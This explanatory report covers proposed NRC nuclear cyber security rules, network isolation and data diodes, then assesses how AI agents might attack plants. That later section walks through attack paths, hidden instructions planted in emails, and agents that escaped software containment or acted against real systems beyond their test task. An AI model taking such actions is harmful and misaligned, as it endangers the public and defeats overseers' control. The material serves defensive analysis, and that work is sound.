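Power Magazine reports that an applicant could analyse a single worst case, called a "maximum hypothetical accident", instead of a wide range of events. This would also simplify the cyber analysis if the worst case covers everything an attacker could make the equipment do. Then, if the worst case would not give anyone a harmful dose, no combination of commands could do so either. An applicant that considered only equipment failures when defining the worst case would not have shown this.

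Power Magazine also reports that Part 57 would make remote and autonomous operation possible, and could let one licensed operator oversee a fleet of reactors. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* reports that the NRC asked the public specific questions about both kinds of operation. The NRC took comments until 15 June and published draft guidance for applicants, *Guidelines for Preparing and Reviewing Applications Under 10 CFR Part 57* (2026).

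Security rules for these reactors have to fit into Part 73, which contains both cyber rules. The NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a table of current rulemakings, lists Part 73 among the parts that the microreactor proposal would amend. The version of 10 CFR 73.110 that the agency proposed in June names Parts 50, 52 and 53 but not Part 57, so the NRC will have to make the two proposals consistent before it finishes them.

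A single control centre would give intruders fewer places to attack, but a successful intruder could control more reactors. Suppose a company owns 20 microreactors, each with its own control room, and intruders have an independent 1% chance each year of taking over each room. There is an 18% chance that they take over at least one room in a given year, but practically no chance that they take over all 20. With one shared centre, the chance of any takeover falls to 1%, but an intruder who succeeds controls the whole fleet. The shared centre could be the better choice for a fleet that can shut down safely by itself, because the owner can spend far more on protecting one centre than on protecting each of 20 control rooms.

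Part 57 would also be demanding for NRC staff. In Exchange Monitor, Fernandez, a former chief of the agency's cyber security branch who later joined the company InfraShield, welcomed the rule as another path to commercial viability. But he warned that the NRC must quickly develop experts who can assess "very different implementations" under several frameworks, which he called a high bar. The agency is also losing experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that those who had left were the most senior staff, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts in fiscal year 2027.

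### Why a remote operator needs a way in

A data diode at the edge of the plant would let a distant operator watch a reactor but not control it. An instruction to lower the power has to travel inward, and the NRC's 2010 guide allows no inward data flow across the boundaries of Levels 3 and 4. A licensee that wants remote control must put a receiver at the reactor and keep a link open to it, and anyone who can send valid-looking messages over that link can also try to control the reactor.

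Autonomous operation does not necessarily need such a link. If a controller at the site adjusts the power by itself, the plant could send its readings out through a diode and receive nothing. Somebody would still have to visit to repair equipment and install software. Those visits are a small burden for one large plant, but a company with dozens of microreactors in distant places would have a strong reason to want remote updates. These are riskier than individual commands because they can change how the equipment behaves from then on.

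A designer can choose how much to let in:

| Arrangement | What travels inward | What an intruder in the control centre could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring only | Nothing | Show the operators false readings |
| Remote shutdown | One on-off signal | Also shut the reactor down, or stop operators from doing so remotely |
| Remote control, with an isolated protection system at the site | Commands to the control system | Also change the power and move ordinary pumps and valves |
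| Remote access to the protection system | Commands or software for the protection system | Possibly disable automatic shutdown |

The remote shutdown arrangement is a reasonable compromise for a reactor that mostly runs itself. The control centre could send a steady signal that keeps the reactor operating, and the reactor would shut down if an operator stopped the signal or somebody cut the line. The holding coil in the Westinghouse trip breaker works on the same principle. The receiver could be a simple electrical contact, which an attacker could only open or close. But every telephone or satellite failure would also shut the reactor down unless the designer added a time delay or a second line.

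With remote control and an isolated protection system, the reactor would have roughly the separation described for Limerick. An intruder could cause shutdowns but could not send anything to the trip logic. The new risk is that the intruder could start from the control centre's network, without first having to get past data diodes as they would at a plant following the NRC's guide.

After an accident, operators sometimes have to do more than shut the reactor down. At a large reactor they may have to spend days restarting pumps and realigning valves, which would be difficult over a remote link that an attacker may control. This is less of a problem at a reactor that can cool itself indefinitely, and an applicant for remote operation will probably have to show that its reactor can do so.

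### Zero-trust architecture

Zero-trust architecture is one answer to the worry that remote access would undermine a guarded perimeter. The NRC's cyber staff have described it as an approach that shifts attention from the perimeter to users, assets and resources, and have published research on how nuclear facilities could use it.

In a conventional network, a firewall inspects traffic at the edge, and computers inside largely accept messages from one another. With zero trust, being inside the network earns a computer nothing, and every request needs its own permission. If an operator 300 miles away wanted to reduce a reactor's power from 100% to 80%, the process might go like this:

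1. The operator's workstation sends the request to a gateway at the reactor site. There is no open connection to the controller at this point.
2. The gateway forwards the details to a policy server, which holds the rules on who may do what.
3. The server checks the operator's identity, whether the workstation is an approved one with up-to-date software, and whether this person may change this setting at this time.
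4. If every check succeeds, the gateway opens a connection to that one controller for that one task, and records it.
5. The gateway closes the connection afterwards, and the next request goes through the same checks.

Zero trust would have helped with some of the early incidents. At Davis-Besse, the worm spread from a consultant's server because the corporate and plant networks accepted the server's traffic. A gateway that let the server contact only the machines it needed to reach would probably have contained the worm. At Hatch 2, a rule allowing the business computer to read from the control system but never write to it would have blocked the reset. Zero trust would have been less useful at Browns Ferry 3, where pump controllers locked up under heavy traffic on a shared network, because a device can be overwhelmed even by packets it would reject.

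The method has weaknesses that a diode does not. An intruder who takes over an approved workstation while an operator is logged in would pass the checks. The policy server and gateway run software that may have flaws, and an intruder who took over the server could rewrite the rules for everything behind it. Many older controllers cannot verify who is sending a message, so the gateway must do it, and anyone who gets past the gateway meets little resistance.

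A plant must also decide what happens when the policy server fails. If the gateway refuses every request, operators could lose remote control in an emergency, but if it allows every request, an attacker could get in by disabling the server. Reactor protection cannot depend on either choice, because a trip signal must go through within seconds even if the server is down.

Zero trust therefore protects a connection as a firewall does, though usually better, and it does not offer the physical guarantee of a missing connection. A licensee could reasonably use zero trust for maintenance networks and remote commands, and a one-way link around the protection system. Replacing the one-way link with zero trust would give up the physical guarantee.

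Cloud computing raises the same question. According to the NRC staff, nuclear facilities may want to use cloud services to manage critical digital assets at several locations. Managing an asset from the cloud, unlike storing its readings there, again requires an inward path, and it makes the provider's staff and software part of the plant's defences. The NRC staff are studying whether a plant could do this safely and may use the results in future guidance.

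### What would change in 10 CFR 73.54

The NRC (2026) published the rewrite, *Modernizing Security Requirements*, on 26 June and took comments until 27 July. It responds to a clause in Executive Order 14300 that tells the agency to make its reactor security rules responsive to "credible risks". The proposed cyber rule compares with the existing rules as follows:

| Provision | 10 CFR 73.54 now | 10 CFR 73.54 as proposed | 10 CFR 73.110 now |
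| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard of protection | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| What to protect | Systems associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness functions, and their support systems | Same | Systems whose compromise could cause either named consequence |
| Place in the security programme | Part of physical protection | Separate programme | Separate rule |
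| Reviews by the licensee | At least every 24 months | As often as the importance to plant safety requires | Same as the proposed 73.54 |
| Consequence or site analysis | Stays at the plant | Same | Part of the cyber security plan |
| Diodes and air gaps | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The proposal would not change the list of protected functions or the requirement that attacks must not adversely affect the functions of protected assets. In the notice, the NRC calls the existing framework performance based and says it already provides reasonable assurance, and it does not claim that the cyber rule is out of date.

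New applicants under Parts 50 and 52 could choose between 10 CFR 73.54 and 10 CFR 73.110. Only plants licensed after the final rule takes effect would have this choice, so existing plants would have to stay with 10 CFR 73.54. NEI's 2014 petition had asked the NRC to tie the rule's scope to serious consequences. The proposal would give new plants something close to that, but not the companies that paid for the long lists of assets described in the petition.

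### "High" and "reasonable" assurance

The NRC proposes to replace "high assurance" because of a decision its commissioners made on 5 October 2016, in a paper about mock-attack inspections. They determined that the term, as security rules use it, is functionally equivalent to the "reasonable assurance" of safety rules, and that the agency should not apply security regulations with a "zero risk" mentality. The proposal would make the same replacement in five other provisions, including the main rules on physical protection and access to plants.

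If the two terms are equivalent, the rewrite does not change what a plant must do, and licensees have been working to the same standard for ten years. The NRC's argument for consistency is also fair, because a regulator that means the same thing in two sets of rules should use the same words, and 10 CFR 73.110 already uses "reasonable".

The words still differ in ordinary meaning, which could matter in a close case. Suppose a licensee proposes a firewall where the NRC's guide calls for one-way data flow. A reviewer who doubts the firewall can now object that it does not give high assurance, though the 2016 decision weakens that objection. The new wording would remove it. Under the current rule, a later commission could also abandon the 2016 interpretation and enforce "high" as written. If the agency removes the word, restoring it would require another rulemaking.

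The proposed rule would have little immediate effect on isolation at existing plants. Their diodes and air gaps are commitments in approved cyber security plans, which the NRC expects licensees to continue to maintain. A licensee would have to change its plan before removing a diode or air gap, and the wording of the rule would affect how hard that change is.

### Reviews, controls and reports

The proposal would end the fixed 24-month interval for a licensee's own security reviews. 10 CFR 73.54 now adopts that interval by referring to the physical security rule, 10 CFR 73.55(m). Under the new paragraph (g), licensees would instead review each part of the cyber programme as often as its importance to plant safety requires, using people who do not run the programme. They would also carry out self-assessments.

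A licensee could use this freedom sensibly, checking its firewall rules every six months and its diodes every four years, or it could postpone all its reviews. If somebody adds an undocumented connection at a random time and the next review finds it, the connection would exist for an average of one year with reviews every two years, and two years with reviews every four. The NRC has also just moved its own inspections from every two years to every three, so both checks could become less frequent at the same time.

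The proposal also does not fully separate cyber security from physical security. The NRC says the cyber review would be independent of the physical security programme, but its proposed 10 CFR 73.55(m) would still require physical security reviews to audit cyber security programmes.

The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), released three days before the proposal, includes a draft Revision 2 of Regulatory Guide 5.71, the agency's guide to the rule. The agency says the changes would cut about 19% of the guide's controls by focusing on safety and security over "general cybersecurity hygiene". If the cut applied to the 147 controls that the Inspector General's auditors counted in existing plans, about 28 would be removed. Licensees could also take credit for good practices they already follow that the guide does not list. "Hygiene" seems to refer more to routine measures for individual devices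 than to one-way links between levels, and the notice's discussion of cyber security does not propose changing data diodes or defensive levels.

The proposed changes to event reporting would matter more. The NRC reports that no licensee has ever made a notification under 10 CFR 73.77, the separate cyber reporting regulation. Licensees have instead used the general procedures for safety and security events. The agency therefore wants to remove the cyber time limits, direct licensees to the general procedures and withdraw the guide that explains the cyber regulation.

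The absence of any notification is a good argument that the regulation is redundant, but it also suggests that the regulation missed some incidents. Intruders got into Wolf Creek's business network in 2017, after the NRC adopted the regulation, and the plant evidently did not report the intrusion under it. The current text covers intelligence gathering for an attack, but the proposed 10 CFR 73.77 would cover only a cyber attack that "adversely impacted a safety or security function".

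Three kinds of event would therefore no longer require a specific cyber report: an attack that could have harmed a function but did not, an attack on emergency preparedness alone, and reconnaissance. Other rules might still require a report in some of these cases. For example, licensees must report suspicious activity to the police, the FBI and the NRC, but whether a deceptive email counts would depend on how the NRC and the plants interpret that rule. Licensees would generally have eight hours, instead of the present one hour, to report an attack that impaired a plant's security equipment, unless it met the conditions for a more urgent report.

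The NRC would learn from these near misses whether somebody is testing the industry's network barriers. Reports of actual harm come too late, and an intruder stopped at a data diode would cause no harm to report.

### Physical security changes that affect computers

Some of the proposed changes outside the cyber rule would also affect network isolation. At present, a person with authority to direct the security force must be on site at all times. Under the proposed 10 CFR 73.55, a licensee could use technology instead, without prior NRC approval, if it describes the arrangement in its physical security plan and keeps a technical justification. A director who only gave instructions by radio from off site would not affect any network boundary, but one who unlocked doors or steered cameras remotely would need an inbound connection to security systems, which the NRC's 2010 guide puts at Level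 4. The cyber rule would still apply to those systems, so the licensee would have to reconcile remote control with its requirements.

Plants could also rely on police or other offsite responders, but would need prior NRC approval to rely on them entirely. Plants would then have to send alarms offsite, which a data diode permits because the data is outgoing.

The proposal would also relax vetting for people who work behind a plant's network barriers and can therefore bypass them. Those with access to, extensive knowledge of or administrative control over protected computers would need a new criminal history check every five years, or every ten if the licensee joins a government service that reports new arrests continuously. The continuous service is arguably better than a five-yearly check, since it can reveal an arrest within days. Licensees would no longer have to recheck credit histories,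 which the NRC considers of little value after the first check, but would still repeat the psychological assessment every five years. Audits of contractors' vetting programmes would be due every 24 months instead of every 12.

The proposal would, however, add a requirement for plants that rely on engineered security features to run performance evaluations that test and challenge their defences, including those against cyber attack. The current routine cyber inspection has no compulsory exercise of this kind. The requirement would apply mainly to new designs, and licensees would decide how often to run the evaluations, but it would shift the emphasis from checking records to testing the protection.

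The NRC also wants applicants to consider safety and security together from the design stage, so that they solve security problems through engineering where possible. Lee and colleagues had recommended much the same for digital protection systems. A designer who decides at the start that the protection system will send data but never receive it can build it that way cheaply, even if an operator runs the rest of the reactor remotely.

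### Savings and objections

The NRC estimates that the package would save $561 million over 30 years at a 7% discount rate, or $1.01 billion at 3%. Nearly all of the savings would go to the industry, with the agency saving between $3.4 million and $6.7 million. These totals cover the whole package, including drug testing, guard training and spent fuel storage, so they are not an estimate of what the cyber security changes would save. At the 7% rate, the savings come to $45.2 million a year, or roughly $800,000 for each of the 57 or so existing sites if all of it went to them.

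In an NRC press release, chairman Ho Nieh said the agency's security rules had "reflected the threats and technologies of the past" and that the proposal would remove unnecessary burdens "without compromising security". The industry had sought relief on similar grounds since at least its 2014 petition, and in 2025 NEI argued that mature programmes needed less inspection. Companies developing small reactors have the most to gain from the cyber security changes, because they could choose the consequence-based rule and design their reactors to suit it.

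The Union of Concerned Scientists objects that the NRC is becoming complacent about terrorism. Its case is strongest on guards, because the proposal would remove the minimum of ten armed responders, cut required tactical drills from four a year to two, and require each member of a shift to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of annually. The objection is weaker on digital isolation, since existing plants would keep their approved plans and the same list of protected functions. It has some merit on reporting and on the licensee's own reviews, because the proposal would make a failed barrier less likely to be noticed.

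### Where the proposals stand

The executive order gave the NRC until about 23 November 2026, 18 months after it was signed, to issue final rules. By late November, the agency had apparently not finalised either the security rewrite or Part 57. In October, according to FedScoop, it described a rule on reusing data from government reactor projects as the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that a final rule on hearing procedures followed on 3 November.

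The proposed security rewrite could still change. The NRC dropped some of its proposals on hearings before making that rule final, including limits on representation by nonlawyers, and it added a subsection to the data rule to answer concerns about lower safety standards. If the agency adopts the security rewrite, it plans to make the rule effective 30 days after publication and require licensees to comply within 180 days. Until then, existing plants remain under the 2009 requirement of high assurance, the 24-month review and the separate time limits for reporting cyber attacks.

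## AI agents and the isolation architecture

The cyber rule requires the same protection whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. But an agent can work around the clock and run in many copies at once, so a barrier that stops most people may not stop it. How much these advantages help the agent at a nuclear plant depends on where it starts and which of the barriers ahead of it are physical.

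### What AI agents have done on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent tries to take over. In 2026 it published results from three of them:

| Range | What it simulates | Successful runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended company network, attacked in 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview: 6 of 10. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
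| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system, attacked in seven steps | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted weakness | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: all 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish The Last Ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version of the model produced the results in the table, which come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

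Cooling Tower is the range that most resembles a power plant. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed it by getting stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The later version succeeded three times, but the sample is small and consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

Zero Energy represents a commercial research company and has nothing to do with reactors. It has separate login systems for its offices, administrators and researchers. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and software that watches each computer for malicious activity, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The agents started with a computer on the network but no login. Their only goal was to recover the scrambled password of the research network's main administrator.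 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 a run. At that price, one attempt on the business network of each of the 57 or so US nuclear sites would cost less than $10,000.

Real networks differ from the test network in important ways. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. No security team watched the network or responded to alarms, and the software had no patches from September 2026 or later. The agents also started closer to their goal than AISI intended, because a mistake in a router's settings let them pose as computers already inside the network.

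The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise a hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, an NCSC deputy technology chief, still thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

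None of the three ranges had human defenders or copied a real plant. Cooling Tower also cannot have had a working data diode across the agent's only route, or no agent could have completed the attack over the network. A range with such a diode would measure an agent's skill only if it also simulated the staff who carry files across, because otherwise every run would end at the diode.

Other researchers are building tests closer to industrial equipment. Most existing benchmarks cover ordinary office and web systems, and *CritBench* (2026) addresses this gap with a set of tasks in simulated digital substations. *PLCBench* (2026) covers what happens after an agent reaches a programmable logic controller, a small computer that runs machinery such as a pump. It tracks the agent's progress from the controller's interface to a lasting physical effect. Getting from one to the other is difficult at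 a plant, because operators and automatic protection respond when a process goes wrong.

According to *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026), the leading AI systems missed hidden weak points, varied a lot between runs and left warning signals on defended networks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three months later, so some of these findings may already be out of date.

AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks agents could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. AISI does not treat the trend as a forecast, but if it continued for the three years between NRC inspections, task length would grow about 200-fold. A firewall that an inspector judged adequate at one visit could face much more capable attackers by the next.

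Plants also cannot count on AI developers to block harmful requests, because anyone can download open-weight models and run them privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that these models trail the best closed models by four to seven months. Help Net Security reports that Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

### Software barriers and a missing return path

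Scientific American reported that in 2026 AI agents got out of test environments that relied on software to contain them, in one case by using a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. Software barriers can have flaws or wrong settings, and an agent can look for them. The faulty router in Zero Energy shows how easily even specialists can leave such errors. A data diode has no return path, so an agent has no such error to look for on that link.

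A diode also deprives the agent of feedback. AISI wrote that the Astra models attacked hardened services by forming hypotheses, testing them and repairing their own tools. Each test needs a reply. On a live network, an agent that needed 500 tries and got each answer in two minutes would finish in about 17 hours. The same 500 tries would take almost ten years if its only way in were a file that staff carried across once a week.

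An attacker with a copy of the same controller could do most of the trial and error elsewhere. Isolation is therefore much better at stopping an AI agent that has to improvise than at stopping a government that can buy the equipment and wait.

### An agent attacking from the internet

An agent that starts outside the plant meets these boundaries in turn:

| Boundary | What is in the way | Kind of stop |
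| --- | --- | --- |
| Internet to company network (Level 0 to 1) | Firewall, mail filters, login checks | Software |
| Company network to site network (1 to 2) | Firewall and access rules | Software |
| Site network to data collection (2 to 3) | Data diode or air gap | Physical |
| Data collection to control and protection (3 to 4) | Diode in the NRC's guide, firewall in one of NEI's examples | Physical or software |
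| Plant controls to protection system, at a plant like Limerick | Transmit-only fibres, and a keyswitch and removable cable for loading software | Physical, with a procedure for using the key |

The agent has a reasonable chance of getting past the two outer boundaries. Human intruders got into Wolf Creek's business network with deceptive emails. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. These skills do not help the agent at the diode.

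The agent would probably look next for a way around the diode. On the outer networks, it could search work orders, suppliers' names and staff emails for signs of a vendor's modem or a temporary cable that nobody removed. A person could do this too, but would take much longer to read ten years of maintenance records. An agent cannot create a physical path from outside, but it could find one that plant staff have forgotten, like the consultant's line at Davis-Besse.

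If an AI agent found a path into Level 3, it would face another one-way link at a plant that follows the NRC's guide, but only a firewall at a plant built like NEI's Example 1. The AISI results suggest that a firewall may be much weaker protection now than in 2010.

### An agent on the company's own network

A licensee might give an AI assistant access to its business network to answer questions about procedures and draft maintenance schedules. The assistant starts at Level 1 with a valid login, so it is already past the outermost boundary. Software permissions determine whether it can reach the site network at Level 2. The diode between Levels 2 and 3 physically blocks it, as it would an outsider.

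An outsider could try to take control of the assistant by hiding instructions in an email or a supplier's document that it reads. An agent can also go beyond its task without anyone attacking it. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents given internet access for a cyber test used it in a few runs to act against real systems.

At a plant, the harm would come through routine business tasks. An AI assistant with permission to issue work orders could order the wrong part or schedule maintenance on both emergency diesel generators in the same week. Nothing physical prevents a bad work order, so the safeguard is procedural and depends on planners and operators noticing the error.

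An AI assistant that only drafts text is probably not a critical digital asset. It could become one if staff relied on it to track which safety equipment was out of service, because a wrong answer could then harm a safety function.

### An agent working for a supplier

A controller's manufacturer may use an AI agent to write or test its software. If the agent put something harmful into an update, by mistake or because somebody had taken control of it, the update would travel inward like this:

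1. **Supplier's review (procedural).** The supplier's own engineers check the code.
2. **Plant boundary (physical).** The diode blocks a remote login, so staff carry the update in on a drive.
3. **Scanning station (software).** The scanner would probably miss new code.
4. **Digital signature (software).** The check succeeds, because the supplier really did sign the file.
5. **Testing (procedural).** Staff try the update before installing it and find only the problems that their tests can reveal.
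6. **Keyswitch and cable (physical).** A technician turns the key and connects the cable, as the procedure requires.

Isolation helps least in this case, because staff open the physical barriers to let an approved update in. It is also the only one of the four cases in which an agent that never enters the plant could put code into all four channels of a digital protection system. A deliberate attack of this kind does not require AI, since Stuxnet's makers got a program across an air gap before 2010. An AI agent could make the malicious code easier to write. It could also introduce an accidental error that reviewers miss.

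The code would have to work without further instructions, and its makers would need to know the plant in detail to determine when it should act. If malicious code blocked an automatic shutdown, operators could still shut down the reactor with the hardwired buttons.

Contractors bring in laptops as well as files. If a laptop running an AI agent joined a Level 4 control network for a day, the agent would have the live two-way connection that the diode otherwise prevents. It could not use a model on OpenAI's servers, because the diode would block the model's answers. A model small enough to run on the laptop would still work, but would very likely be weaker than Astra. Plants rely on procedures to stop this, with rules about which laptops may connect and what software they carry.

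### AI software inside the inner levels

A plant might also install AI software behind its diodes, for example to spot unusual traffic on a control network or early signs of a failing pump. A cloud service could not do this, because the diodes would let the readings out but would not let the answer back in. Staff would have to carry the model in and run it on a computer behind the diodes.

The barriers that remain depend on where the model runs:

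| Location of the model | What separates it from safety functions | Kind of stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Level 3 | Diode or firewall to Level 4 | Physical or software |
| The plant control network in Level 4 | One-way links out of the protection system, and fixed logic that gives safety commands priority | Mostly physical |
| One division of the protection system | The other divisions and the manual shutdown buttons | Physical |

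An AI model on the control network would be one step from the turbine and feedwater controls, with perhaps only software permissions in between. If a model ran inside the protection system, the other divisions would protect against its failure only if they did not run the same model.

Outsiders could not send the model instructions over the network, so the main concern would be how it behaves on its own. Engineers can trace the branches of an ordinary trip program, but nobody can read the millions or billions of numbers in a large AI model as a list of instructions. A digital signature on the model file does not show how the model will react to an unusual combination of pressure and temperature.

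A model that kept learning while in use would also conflict with the position the NRC applied at Limerick that nobody should be able to alter a division's software while the division is operating. A fixed model that reads a copy of the data over a one-way link and writes only to a screen avoids most of these problems. It would affect the plant only through the people who read the screen.

The UK's NCSC has similar worries. It said in its annual report that AI has given hostile actors more points of attack at critical infrastructure, including power stations, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

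### The return path through people

People can carry information in the direction that a diode blocks. The NRC's cyber staff have noted the industry's growing interest in using AI to improve operations, and a monitoring service outside the diode might work like this:

1. Vibration and temperature readings leave through the diode.
2. An AI model on the company network, or in a supplier's cloud, looks for signs of wear.
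3. The model recommends taking a pump out of service or loading new settings into a controller.
4. An engineer approves the recommendation and writes a work order.
5. A technician does the work, sometimes with a file on a memory stick.

By the end of this path, software outside the diode has changed equipment inside it. Except for the scan of the memory stick, the checks along the way are procedural. The path is much slower than a network link, but it can still carry a short instruction such as "bypass pressure channel 2."

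How well the engineer checks the advice therefore matters a lot. Suppose, hypothetically, that an engineer sees 200 recommendations a month, or 2,400 a year, and one in 1,000 is harmful. If the engineer catches 90% of the harmful ones, one will get through about every four years. But people tend to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, so the engineer might check less carefully after a long run of good advice. If the catch rate fell to 50%, more than one a year would get through.

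Most bad advice from an AI would waste money or lead operators to disable one pump that has a spare. Advice to disable the spare as well, or to bypass a protection channel, is more dangerous. A plant's licence limits how long the plant may run with safety equipment out of service, and operators can apply those limits without consulting the AI.

An attacker on the outer network could make harmful advice look sensible by falsifying the readings. If the copied data falsely showed a bearing overheating, a careful engineer might agree to shut down a healthy pump while its spare was under repair. Checking a display or gauge on the inner side before acting takes little effort and would expose the false reading.

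Reliance on the service can also grow without any change to the wiring, so a licensee that reviews only its wiring would miss it. Like the workshop screen described earlier, the service can stay off the plant's list of critical digital assets as long as nobody depends on it for safety work. If the plant then stopped sending workers to check the diesel room because the AI was monitoring the temperature, the service would be supporting a safety system from the less protected side of the diode.

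### Disturbing the grid from outside

An attacker can also affect a plant through the grid, without entering any of the plant's networks, because a shut-down reactor still needs electricity for cooling and normally takes it from the grid. Grid companies are mostly responsible for protecting the grid beyond the plant's first connection.

Many agents working together could attack substations, other power stations or large numbers of connected appliances. According to *CritBench*, a successful attack on a digital substation could lead to cascading blackouts or destroy transformers. An attack through appliances is more speculative. Turning on 300,000 three-kilowatt heaters would add 900 MW of demand, straining the grid about as much as losing a reactor. Grid operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of a large unit, so one such jump would probably not cause a blackout, but repeated jumps combined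 with attacks on substations might.

Attacks on connected equipment already happen. Eastern Eye's *AI cyberattacks could cripple UK's hospitals, power stations by 2028* reports that hackers manipulated refrigeration controls at French supermarkets in October 2026 and that some units rose above 50°C. The reported damage was spoiled food, which is far less serious than a blackout. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that the NCSC said on 3 November that Britain should prepare for such an attack within that period.

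If a plant loses the grid while running, the reactor shuts down and onsite equipment takes over the cooling:

- Emergency diesel generators start automatically and power the cooling pumps.
- Steam-driven pumps at many plants use steam from the decay heat, so they need no alternating current.
- Batteries keep essential instruments and controls working for some hours.
- Portable pumps and generators are a further backup, which the NRC required after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, where a tsunami disabled the diesels after an earthquake had cut off the grid.

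None of this equipment needs a signal from outside the plant. Nine US reactors shut down in the blackout of August 2003, and diesel generators powered the ones that lost offsite power.

A long outage is much more dangerous than a short one. If a diesel has a 0.1% chance of breaking down in each hour of running, it has a 2.4% chance of failing within a day and a 15% chance within a week. For two diesels that fail independently, without repairs, the chance of losing both rises from about 0.06% in a day to 2.4% in a week, or roughly 40 times. One week without the grid would therefore be worse than ten separate one-day outages, leaving aside the chance that a diesel fails to start. Plants can repair a diesel and bring in more fuel, but a week-long regional blackout would make both harder.

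An attacker could do more damage by combining a blackout with malicious code in the diesels' digital governors. The code would have to get into the plant first, most likely in a supplier's update.

### What the NRC has said about AI

10 CFR 73.54 does not mention AI, but its title refers to digital computer and communication systems and networks, which include a computer running an AI model. AI software that is part of a critical system is therefore a critical digital asset, and the licensee must analyse its security impact before installing it. According to NRC's *Super Intelligence*, the agency is replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its communications under an executive order of 29 September 2026, though it means the same technologies. Anyone searching the agency's website now has to look for the new term.

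Most of what the NRC has published about AI concerns systems that it or its licensees might use. In June 2023, it began assessing whether its regulations and guidance were adequate and flexible enough for AI in the activities it regulates. One of its research projects uses machine learning to characterise the cyber security state of a system.

The cyber staff's presentation on inspections covers three related subjects:

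- **AI.** The staff have published research on using AI to analyse cyber events, and are studying its other benefits and risks as part of a plant's cyber defences.
- **Cloud services.** The research mentioned earlier concerns how to limit the added risk from vulnerabilities at third parties.
- **Autonomous operation.** The staff have published a possible framework for characterising autonomous systems and are still studying the operational and cyber risks.

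In May 2026 the NRC asked contractors for bids to map the cyber security risks of AI at operating and new reactors and find gaps in the agency's guidance, according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026).

The NRC also wrote a report on AI with the British and Canadian nuclear regulators. MeriTalk quotes them as calling AI's rapid pace "somewhat antithetical to the slow and methodical change process" of the nuclear industry. They suggested continuous monitoring, a modular approach and clear documentation. Slow change is a weakness if a plant has to keep a firewall ahead of the newest AI models, but it helps protect a diode because the main danger there is that somebody alters the installation.

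The NRC has said much less in public about AI agents as attackers. It may have done more in private, because it withholds the details of the attacker that plants must defend against.

### The disagreement over isolation

All of AISI's published results are consistent with the view that isolation is enough. The agents succeeded on networks that responded to them, whereas a data diode has no receiver at the inner end of its fibre, so even a highly skilled agent could not send anything in through it. At a plant that follows the NRC's guide, a remote agent would need an undocumented path past the diodes and then a way into a protection system that mostly sends data and accepts very little. It would also have to defeat several channels at once, along with the manual shutdown buttons and the emergency cooling. Where the trip logic is analogue, it has no software to attack. Supply chain attacks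 are possible, but governments could mount them before AI agents existed, and the checks against them do not depend on who wrote the malicious code.

The opposing argument is that a diode makes only its own link impossible to cross, while a plant needs updates, test equipment, contractors and advice from outside. AI makes these routes easier to exploit by finding forgotten connections and writing code that scanners have never seen. Modernisation adds more routes, since digital protection systems need software. Isolation can also make the inner networks more fragile. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours, which is hardly possible where staff have to carry in and test every update. An intruder who gets inside may therefore find old flaws still open. Some approved plans may also have a firewall at the innermost boundary, as NEI's template allows.

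Isolation seems more effective against live remote control of a protection system than against code and advice that people carry in. The main dispute is whether a file that can receive no further instructions could disable both the automatic shutdown and the cooling. That looks very difficult without detailed knowledge of the plant. An AI agent could help an attacker interpret stolen drawings, but it would still need the right ones, and the attacker could not test the whole plan on a real reactor.

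Published cyber ranges do not settle how AI agents would fare against a plant's isolation architecture, because they do not simulate people who carry files or follow advice. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI intends to strengthen network isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to start some runs outside the network and others inside. A useful range for nuclear plants would also need a data diode, a scanning station and technicians who sometimes skip a step.
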